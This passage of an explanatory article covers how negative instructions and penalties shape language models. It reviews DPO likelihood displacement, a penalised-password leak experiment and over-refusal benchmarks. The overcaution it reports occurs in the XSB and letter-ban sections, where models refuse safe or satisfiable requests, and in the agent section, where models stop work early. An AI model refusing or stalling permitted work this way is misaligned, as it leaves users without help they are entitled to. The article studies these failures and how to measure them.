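| Margin (good − bad) | 0 | 8 | +8 |

With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the good answer is now about a seventh as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the good answer's log-probability had risen to −9 and the bad answer's had fallen to −17.

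Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the good answer's probability. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers. If training makes both "Ultimately" and "At the end of the day" less likely, the writing assistant may instead write "In the end", which is fine, or "When all is said and done", which is another cliché.

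In their simplest experiment, they trained models on a single prompt with two one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
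| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |

The probability of the opposite answer rose when the two training answers had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues explain that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves it in the direction of its internal representation of "No" minus that of "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and what remains can favour "Yes".

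The same thing happened when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each request, and refusals were always ranked above harmful answers. But for over 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so training penalised one refusal in favour of another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues prevented this fall by measuring how similarly the model represented the two answers in each pair and keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike. Adding the ordinary loss on good answers also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less. Similar wording did not predict displacement, so a developer can't find the risky pairs just by reading them.

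Displacement is likely to do more damage where few answers are correct. A product update can be worded acceptably in many ways, but when training shifts probability away from the right answer to a sum, most of the alternatives are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning.

### Penalising common mistakes and rare ones

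Penalizing an output that was already unlikely can also backfire. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), such a penalty moves probability from nearly every output to the one that was already most likely. If that output is also undesirable, the penalty makes it even more likely.

DPO is prone to this because the weight it gives each pair of answers falls slowly. In the worked example, the bad answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.31. An unlikelihood penalty would have almost disappeared by then.

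Penalties can work well on mistakes the model itself makes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B attempt 7,500 maths problems, eight times each per round, and trained it only by penalising wrong attempts. It then solved 94.0% of test problems on the first try, compared with 93.9% for a standard method that also rewards correct attempts.

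The penalty is strongest on tokens that have a substantial probability, and it shifts that probability towards alternatives that were already likely. If the model wrongly answers "6" and its next most likely answer is the correct one, "7", penalising "6" is enough to fix the error. Qwen3-4B probably had good alternatives available, since the original model scored 94.5% when allowed to reason at length.

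Penalties therefore suppress an output most reliably when the model produces it often and the most likely replacement is acceptable. The replacement for a verbal habit may be another unwanted habit. If OpenAI had penalised only the word "goblin", its models might have written "gremlin" more often.

### Why plausible wrong answers teach more

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (March 2025), Hamdan and Yuret separated what a model learns from right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones, both with the ordinary loss. To answer a multiple-choice question, they scored each option like this:

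score = log P(option) in the right-answer copy − log P(option) in the wrong-answer copy

The second copy of the model learns to produce wrong answers, and the subtraction turns this into a penalty on those answers. The method avoids displacement because neither copy is trained to avoid any output, but it can't easily generate text.

| Model | Test | Original | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
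|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC (school science) | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag (completing a text) | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Increasing the number of wrong answers in training from 64 to 128 raised Mistral's accuracy on ARC by nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret think the wrong answers brought out knowledge the model already had, because so few examples can't have taught it much science.

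They also varied the wrong answers. For "Which substance is a compound?", a plausible wrong answer is "salt water", an irrelevant answer taken from another science question is "reduce the energy requirements", and an answer taken from an unrelated test is "is playing the piano". All three kinds helped, but plausible answers helped most. The wrong-answer copy might partly have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, but that can't explain the whole advantage of plausible answers, because the irrelevant science answers came from the same test.

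Plausible wrong answers probably teach more because the model confuses them with right ones. Training on right answers alone barely lowered the probability of these wrong answers. The copy fine-tuned on wrong answers made them much more likely and made right answers less likely, even though it saw no right answers in that training. The subtraction therefore helps separate "salt water" from the correct answer, "table salt", but the model needs little help to reject "is playing the piano".

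This seems to conflict with the finding that similar pairs cause displacement. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested plausible errors in DPO itself. They trained a model to write convincing maths solutions with wrong answers, and used these as the bad half of each pair. This gave the best average score on all three models tested, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only about 2% higher than it had before DPO.

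The two results are compatible if a wrong answer can look convincing without being too similar to the right one inside the model. Di and colleagues' pairs also always contained one right and one wrong final answer, while most of the harmful refusal pairs contained two answers of the same kind. For the writing assistant, "Ultimately, customers want their parcels on time" and the same sentence with "At the end of the day" in place of "Ultimately" would make a very clear pair. The firm should still check that training on this pair doesn't lower the probability of both sentences.

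### Passwords a model learned not to write

To avoid a specific text, a model may have to memorise it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether it could then produce text that it had seen only in penalised examples. The model was Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Each password had 16 tokens, drawn from a set of 26.
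2. DPO taught it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 particular ones, still after "regular". Roger froze the later half of the network, so the earlier half had to store these passwords.
3. The model learned to write 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalties after "regular" continued.

The model never saw the other 5% as text to imitate, but after "reverse" it gave their tokens a probability of about 4.3% each, 13% more than the 3.8% expected by chance. It had apparently learned that "reverse" called for the passwords it avoided after "regular", and applied this rule to the other 5%.

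The leak was small. A whole password became about seven times as likely, but with 26¹⁶ possibilities it was still practically impossible to guess. Roger measured the effect at its peak during the third stage, though random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance. The leak also required the two prefixes and the frozen layers, and it appeared in only some Pythia models when fewer than 25% of the passwords were held out.

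Information can also leak more easily, without a third stage. Roger points out that someone who can see the model's probabilities could look for suspiciously unlikely text.

Direct replications are hard to find. In the nearest later evidence, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary DPO made it easier for an attacker to work out which answer a training pair favoured than the model's general abilities would explain. So models trained with DPO can memorise preferences, but this doesn't show that they will write the rejected answers.

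The risk is greatest when the penalised text contains something the model hadn't already learned, such as a password or an unpublished security flaw, and later training encourages the model to recall that text. Penalising "at the end of the day" reveals nothing, because every model has already learned the phrase.

### Harmless text that shares the penalty

A penalty can also lower the probability of harmless text, because the factor K that Lu and colleagues used to explain false refusals applies here too. If the model uses the same weights to produce "At the end of the day, customers want their parcels on time" and "We collect parcels at the end of the day", penalizing the first sentence will tend to make the second less likely.

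Bad answers also contain good parts. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model only on maths solutions with wrong final answers. The resulting model did far better on a competition test than the developer's instruction-trained version, and only 5% to 10% worse across the tests than a model trained on correct solutions. The wrong solutions included useful habits, such as checking earlier steps. Penalising the whole solution would discourage those habits along with the mistake.

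In a related result, Adolphs and colleagues found that training their chatbot against contradictions sometimes made it worse on other conversations. They could control this trade-off by changing the weight of the penalty. But a narrow decline in ability may not show up in general scores like theirs, and none of these experiments counted harmless uses of the penalised text.

The firm could limit the spread by penalising only the tokens of the phrase, not the whole draft. It could also add pairs in which the preferred answer uses the phrase literally, such as one that gives a correct collection time instead of a vague one.

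## How wording and model strength change both failures

Most people who use a writing assistant can't retrain it, but they can reword a prohibition or try a stronger model. The table compares seven ways to keep "at the end of the day" out of product updates. The effects it lists are predictions based on how mentions and bans seem to work, and the last column gives the evidence for them.

| Wording | Example | Unwanted uses | Harmless cases | Evidence |
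|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the phrase | "Do not use 'at the end of the day'." | The ban removes some, but the mention may add some | The assistant may avoid literal uses | Several tests, none with a neutral mention |
| Name the category | "Do not use clichés." | No mention effect, but the model may not count the phrase as a cliché | The assistant may avoid other idioms | One comparison with a named ban, for unwanted uses only |
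| Say what to do instead | "Start each sentence with the news itself." | Fewer | Few losses, unless the instruction is too broad | Indirect |
| Give the reason | "Customers skim these updates, so do not use 'at the end of the day'." | Little change | Depends on the reason | Prediction only |
| Allow a look-alike | "'We collect parcels at the end of the day' is fine." | Possibly more, because the phrase appears again | Fewer losses | Prediction only, for prompts |
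| Repeat the rule | The same ban at the start and end of the prompt | Fewer if repetition strengthens the ban more than the mention | More losses | Company advice without figures |
| Use capitals | "NEVER use 'at the end of the day'." | Probably fewer | More losses | Company advice without figures |

### Naming the phrase or its category

In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, banning a concept by name worked about as well as banning it by description. But a description like "a large white arctic mammal" identifies its target far more precisely than "clichés" does.

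OpenAI and Anthropic give different advice on listing what to avoid. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a sample instruction that lists words and phrases to avoid, including "delve", "foster", "leverage" and "it's worth noting". In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic recommends short general instructions and claims that, for this model, a brief request for brevity works as well as a list of habits to avoid. Neither company publishes test results for this advice, and OpenAI tells developers to evaluate its sample prompts on their own work.

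Banning the words "foster" and "leverage" could cause trouble for a charity that works with foster children, or for a bank reporting on leverage in the sense of debt. A strong model would probably allow these uses, but a developer should check.

Categories can be too broad as well. Google warns developers that Gemini 3 may apply an instruction such as "do not infer" so broadly that it fails at basic arithmetic. For example, if a user asks for a company's profit and adds "Do not infer", the model may refuse to subtract costs from revenue. Google suggests telling the model to calculate and reason from the supplied text, and not to use outside information. This prohibition is narrower, and the instruction also states what is allowed. Google gives no figures for this change either.

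### Saying what to do instead

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users to "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do." The advice appears in a section on formatting, where the example replaces a ban on markdown (symbols that produce bold text, bullet points and so on) with a request for flowing paragraphs. Google's *Prompt design strategies* makes a similar claim about examples. It compares two prompts for writing haikus. The first forbids ending with a question and includes a haiku that ends with one. The second requires ending with an assertion and includes a haiku that does so. Because both the rule and the example change, even a test of these two prompts could not show which change mattered.

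The advice should work because a positive instruction doesn't have to mention the unwanted output and tells the model what to produce instead. A model told only to avoid markdown still has to choose another format.

The closest test is in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026). Models followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because a ban requires the model to suppress code it would otherwise write.

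But developers mostly ban things that models tend to do. Bans may therefore fail more often because they go against those tendencies, whatever their wording. A fair test would compare two instructions with the same goal, such as "do not use inline styles" and "put all styles in a separate file". The paper proposes turning "do not use Y, use Z instead" into explicit steps for Z, but does not test this.

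A ban that names the forbidden subject can fail even when the prompt offers an alternative. Castricato and colleagues gave their chatbots another subject to discuss, but the OpenHermes models did no better with the ban than without it. The Petrified Forest signs suggest that positive wording isn't always better for people either.

A suggested replacement can also be overused. An assistant told to write "ultimately" instead of "at the end of the day" may put "ultimately" in every update because the word is now in its prompt. Describing the sentence the user wants, without supplying a stock word, should avoid this, but that is also only a prediction.

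### Reasons and exceptions

Anthropic suggests giving the reason for a rule. In its example, the prompt explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't know how to pronounce ellipses, instead of just saying "NEVER use ellipses". Anthropic says Claude can generalise from the explanation, but doesn't report how the change affects violations or harmless cases.

Giving a reason for a ban can make it wider or narrower. A model that knows about the speech engine might also leave out emojis, which the original rule allowed, but keep ellipses in a file that nobody will hear. For the writing assistant, "customers skim these updates" is a reason to cut filler and keep delivery times. "Customers find the phrase vague" would be a reason to cut "at the end of the day" even when it refers to a delivery time.

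An allowed example that resembles a forbidden one shows the boundary more directly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* applies this idea to agents by telling developers to name safe actions, such as reading files and running tests, alongside those that need approval. The best evidence comes from training, where harmless requests that resembled harmful ones reduced false refusals far more than ordinary harmless requests did. In a prompt, the allowed example may also weaken the rule, as asking the model to check for relevance did in Stephan and colleagues' experiment.

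An exception need not repeat the banned phrase. "Ordinary references to times are fine" covers the parcel collection without quoting it.

### Repetition, capitals and position

OpenAI warns that repeating rules such as "ask first" or "do not mutate" (do not change anything) can make GPT-5.6 ask for approval before safe, expected actions. This looks like a shift in response bias, meaning the model becomes more reluctant to act in general.

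Capitals may have a similar effect. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models did. An instruction beginning "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", written to make an older model use a tool often enough, might make these models use it too often. Anthropic suggests writing "Use this tool when..." instead. This example is a request, but a capitalised ban could similarly make a model avoid more than intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to keep words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules with no exceptions, and to describe how to decide in other cases. Anthropic's own sample prompts still contain "DO NOT" and "NEVER".

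Google recommends putting negative constraints at the end of a complex prompt, because Gemini 3 may drop them if they come too early. But when a ban names the phrase, this also puts the phrase close to the answer, and Mann and colleagues found that a banned word was most likely soon after the ban. A ban that doesn't name the phrase avoids this problem.

A prompt can also draw the model's attention to the negation itself. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) tested whether prompts with warnings or personas (roles for the model to play) helped models interpret negated statements accurately. These prompts raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17 percentage points over most of the strongest alternatives, and accuracy on what Barreto and Jana call distractor negation by up to 25.14 points. These are the largest gains, so typical ones were smaller. Reordering a prompt without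 changing its meaning also made the results unstable.

It is unclear how much this helps with prohibitions because, as Rana points out, understanding a negated sentence and following a negative instruction are different abilities.

Barreto and Jana also found that, within a model family, accuracy depended more on attention to negation words than on model size. But attention may not explain why bans fail, because in Rana's experiment it looked much the same whether the ban failed or worked.

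### Repairing a false refusal

When a model has already refused a harmless request, changing the request may work better than changing the rules. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this with XSB, a benchmark of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. Each prompt is marked with the words most likely to cause a refusal, such as "strangle" in a question about tangled Christmas lights.

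They first used a method called SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to the model's answer, to find the trigger. It identified the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82. They then tried three repairs:

- **Ignore-word instruction:** add a sentence such as "ignore the word *strangle*".
- **Rephrasing:** have a language model rewrite the request with the same meaning but less alarming words.
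- **Attention steering:** reduce the model's attention to the trigger and slightly lower the scores of related tokens.

The table averages results for four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates for each model and then averaged.

| Repair | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 50.3% | 1.3 |
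| Ignore-word instruction | 93.0% | 52.6% | 1.4 |
| Rephrasing | 97.7% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| Attention steering | 95.7% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

All three repairs made the models answer more requests, both safe and unsafe, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Rephrasing raised d′ in every model, meaning that the models distinguished better between safe and unsafe requests, whereas attention steering mostly made them more permissive. The ignore-word instruction had the smallest effect on safe prompts, perhaps because it repeats the alarming word.

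Rephrasing won't work for every request. One of the safe prompts asks for a Spanish translation of "How to make a bomb", and softening the wording would change the sentence to be translated. Attention steering requires control over the model's internal processing, so customers of a closed model can't use it. The models in this test were unusually permissive, answering half of the unsafe prompts before any repair, and a stricter model might respond differently.

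### What the companies have measured

Some company guides do contain figures, but these compare whole prompts. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and used 41% to 66% fewer tokens. OpenAI had removed repeated instructions and examples and simplified its descriptions of tools, so the gain doesn't show the effect of removing or rewriting a prohibition.

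Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) quotes a real prohibition and its replacement. The system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to tell the model to write no comments by default and never to write long ones. This rule was sometimes wrong, since very complex code may need a long comment and some users want more documentation. Anthropic kept the rule anyway because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it. The new prompt tells the model to write code that reads like the code around it, and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

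The rewrite replaces three bans with a positive standard that also covers the exceptions. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for its newer models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". But the rewrite was one of many changes, and those evaluations may not penalise unwanted comments. The result suggests that strong models can do without many rules, but it doesn't show that the new wording controls comments better than the old.

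### From inverse scaling to current models

Early research suggested that stronger models would be worse at following negative instructions. Jang, Ye and Seo (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, added a negation to the prompts for nine tasks. They tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3 and InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Performance on the negated prompts fell as the models grew. Giving the models examples or fine-tuning them on negated prompts did not reverse the trend.

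This pattern, in which larger models do worse, is called inverse scaling. It could arise if the models ignored the negation. A model that answers 60% of ordinary questions correctly would then fail 60% of the questions that ask for a wrong answer, and one that answers 90% correctly would fail 90%.

The trend no longer holds in general. For example, when Farajidizaji and Raina told Qwen3.5 models to answer reading questions incorrectly, the largest model nearly always did, while the smallest almost never did.

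Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that score "do" and "do not" instructions separately are hard to find. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives a detailed breakdown for one prohibition, a ban on using a particular letter. It sorts 5,267 failures by 15 models into types, and the table shows the main types for eight of the models.

| Model | Used the letter in the text itself | Used it while restating the rule | Used it while explaining a refusal |
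|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 235 | 52 | 1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 156 | 32 | 1 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 72 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 0 | 443 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34 | 0 | 397 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 144 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 566 | 30 | 3 |

With the number of tests per model held equal, newer Claude and GPT models broke the rule in their text less often than older ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also a 2026 model, broke it far more often, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the rule.

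Most of the GPT failures were refusals, in which the model explained that it could not satisfy the request. Refusing was reasonable if the combination of rules was impossible to satisfy, but was over-avoidance if it was possible. A score that counted only appearances of the letter would not distinguish these refusals from ordinary violations.

In 46 of its 146 failures, Claude 4.7 Opus used the banned letter while restating the rule. A developer can probably prevent this by asking for the text alone. Letter bans are hard for models because they process text as tokens, without direct access to the letters in each one, so these results may not generalize well to bans on words or phrases.

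Model strength also seems to matter when a prompt contains many rules. *LIFT* (2026) gave models writing tasks with constraints attached to particular sections of a document. When the researchers kept the number of constraints per section fixed and added more elsewhere, the leading models did only slightly worse, while smaller models kept getting worse. In weaker models, constraints that required judgement, such as "avoid filler", also did more damage than those a program could check, such as "do not use this phrase".

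For over-avoidance, the models that Yuan and colleagues tested on XSB without any repairs provide a rough comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 3.9% | 81.3% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 5.4% | 83.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 27.4% | 90.9% | 1.9 |

These rates include partial refusals. The two larger models distinguished safe from unsafe prompts better, though they also refused fewer unsafe ones. The paper gives two figures for Qwen2-VL's refusals of safe prompts, 27.4% in its breakdown by type and 57.2% in the text. The higher figure would make its d′ lower still. Qwen2-VL handles images as well as text, so size may not be the reason it did worse.

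An old prohibition can also become harmful with a stronger model. Anthropic offers a sample instruction against excessive formatting, but warns that Claude Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models. The instruction can make that model leave out structure the content needs.

### Long conversations and agent tasks

An agent may need to follow a prohibition hours after reading it. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 retains instructions well over tasks lasting several days, but gives no violation rates. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier OpenAI models and is more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads. An unclear or conflicting line in one of those files may therefore make it stop work early. OpenAI suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the line when this happens, which would help a developer trace over-avoidance to its source.

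Anthropic offers developers an instruction that forbids Claude to send any payment, even an approved one. This sensible ban can block a harmless step. In some systems, the only payment tool holds each payment until a person approves it, so Claude can't request approval without making a call that the ban forbids. Anthropic recommends adding a separate tool for requesting payments, or leaving out part of the ban and having a person approve each call. It also notes that the instruction "doesn't enforce anything", so a person should approve any call that can move money.

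Yuan and colleagues measured refusals over longer conversations. They wrote 30 scenarios, such as a fictional world of magic or a language lesson, each with 20 requests that were harmless in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the requests in the first five turns and 56% over all 20, which implies about 51% in the last 15.

They attribute the decline to errors that build up as the model reads its own earlier answers. However, they apparently gave the scenario only at the first turn, then supplied up to four of the model's most recent answers at each later turn. By the sixth turn, even the model's first answer was no longer in its context. The model may have refused a question about silent suffocation because nothing left in its context showed that the question was about magic. A developer could test this by repeating the scenario at every turn.

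Some refusals come from separate classifiers rather than from the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both run classifiers that can block dangerous requests or answers, and both acknowledge that these sometimes stop legitimate work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Rewording a prohibition in the system prompt is unlikely to fix such a refusal, so a tester should record whether the model or a classifier stopped the answer.

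### A rewrite and a test plan

Suppose the writing assistant's prompt contains this rule:

> NEVER use clichés like "at the end of the day". Do NOT use filler phrases.

A possible rewrite is:

> Customers skim these updates, so start each sentence with the news itself. Give times and dates in ordinary words.

The rewrite removes the phrase, the capitals and the overlapping second ban. It adds a reason, describes the sentences the firm wants, and explicitly allows references to times without quoting an example. Most of these choices are based on predictions, and the new rule could have its own side effects, such as a string of abrupt sentences.

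If the phrase still appears too often, the firm could add a narrow ban, such as "Do not use 'at the end of the day' to mean 'ultimately'."

To compare the versions, the firm could run this test:

1. Collect about 300 different requests for product updates, 100 harmless look-alikes and 100 unrelated tasks. The look-alikes should include payment terms, closing times and parcel collections.
2. Run every task under the four conditions (no added sentence, neutral mention, named ban and unnamed ban) and with the rewrite. Put the added text in the same place each time and change nothing else.
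3. Use a program to find the phrase in the product updates. Have someone who doesn't know which prompt produced each draft decide whether the phrase is filler or refers to a time.
4. Have the same person check the look-alikes and unrelated tasks for refusals, missing information and awkward substitutes such as "on the 30th or 31st".
5. Calculate the mention, negation and net effects from the product updates. For the other tasks, compare each version with the one that has no added sentence.

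Three hundred drafts per version would be enough to detect a large effect. If the true rates were 10% after a neutral mention and 4% after a named ban, about 280 drafts per version would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Distinguishing 4% from 2% would take about 1,140 per version. If the phrase never appears in 300 drafts, its true rate could still be as high as 1%.

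| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase is common with no added sentence | Semantic pressure | Describe the wanted sentence, or use a stronger model |
| A neutral mention makes it much more common | Priming | Remove the phrase from the prompt |
| The named ban does no better than the neutral mention | The ban has little effect | Move the ban nearer the end, or state what to do instead |
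| Only the look-alikes get worse | Over-avoidance of similar cases | Narrow the ban or add an exception |
| The look-alikes and unrelated tasks both get worse | General caution or confusion | Remove repeated rules and capitals |

The firm should repeat the test when it changes models, since a ban that an old model needed may do harm in a new one. If the phrase must never reach a customer, a program should check each finished draft as well. Anthropic similarly recommends handling unwanted opening lines with a direct instruction first, and then with software that removes any that still appear.
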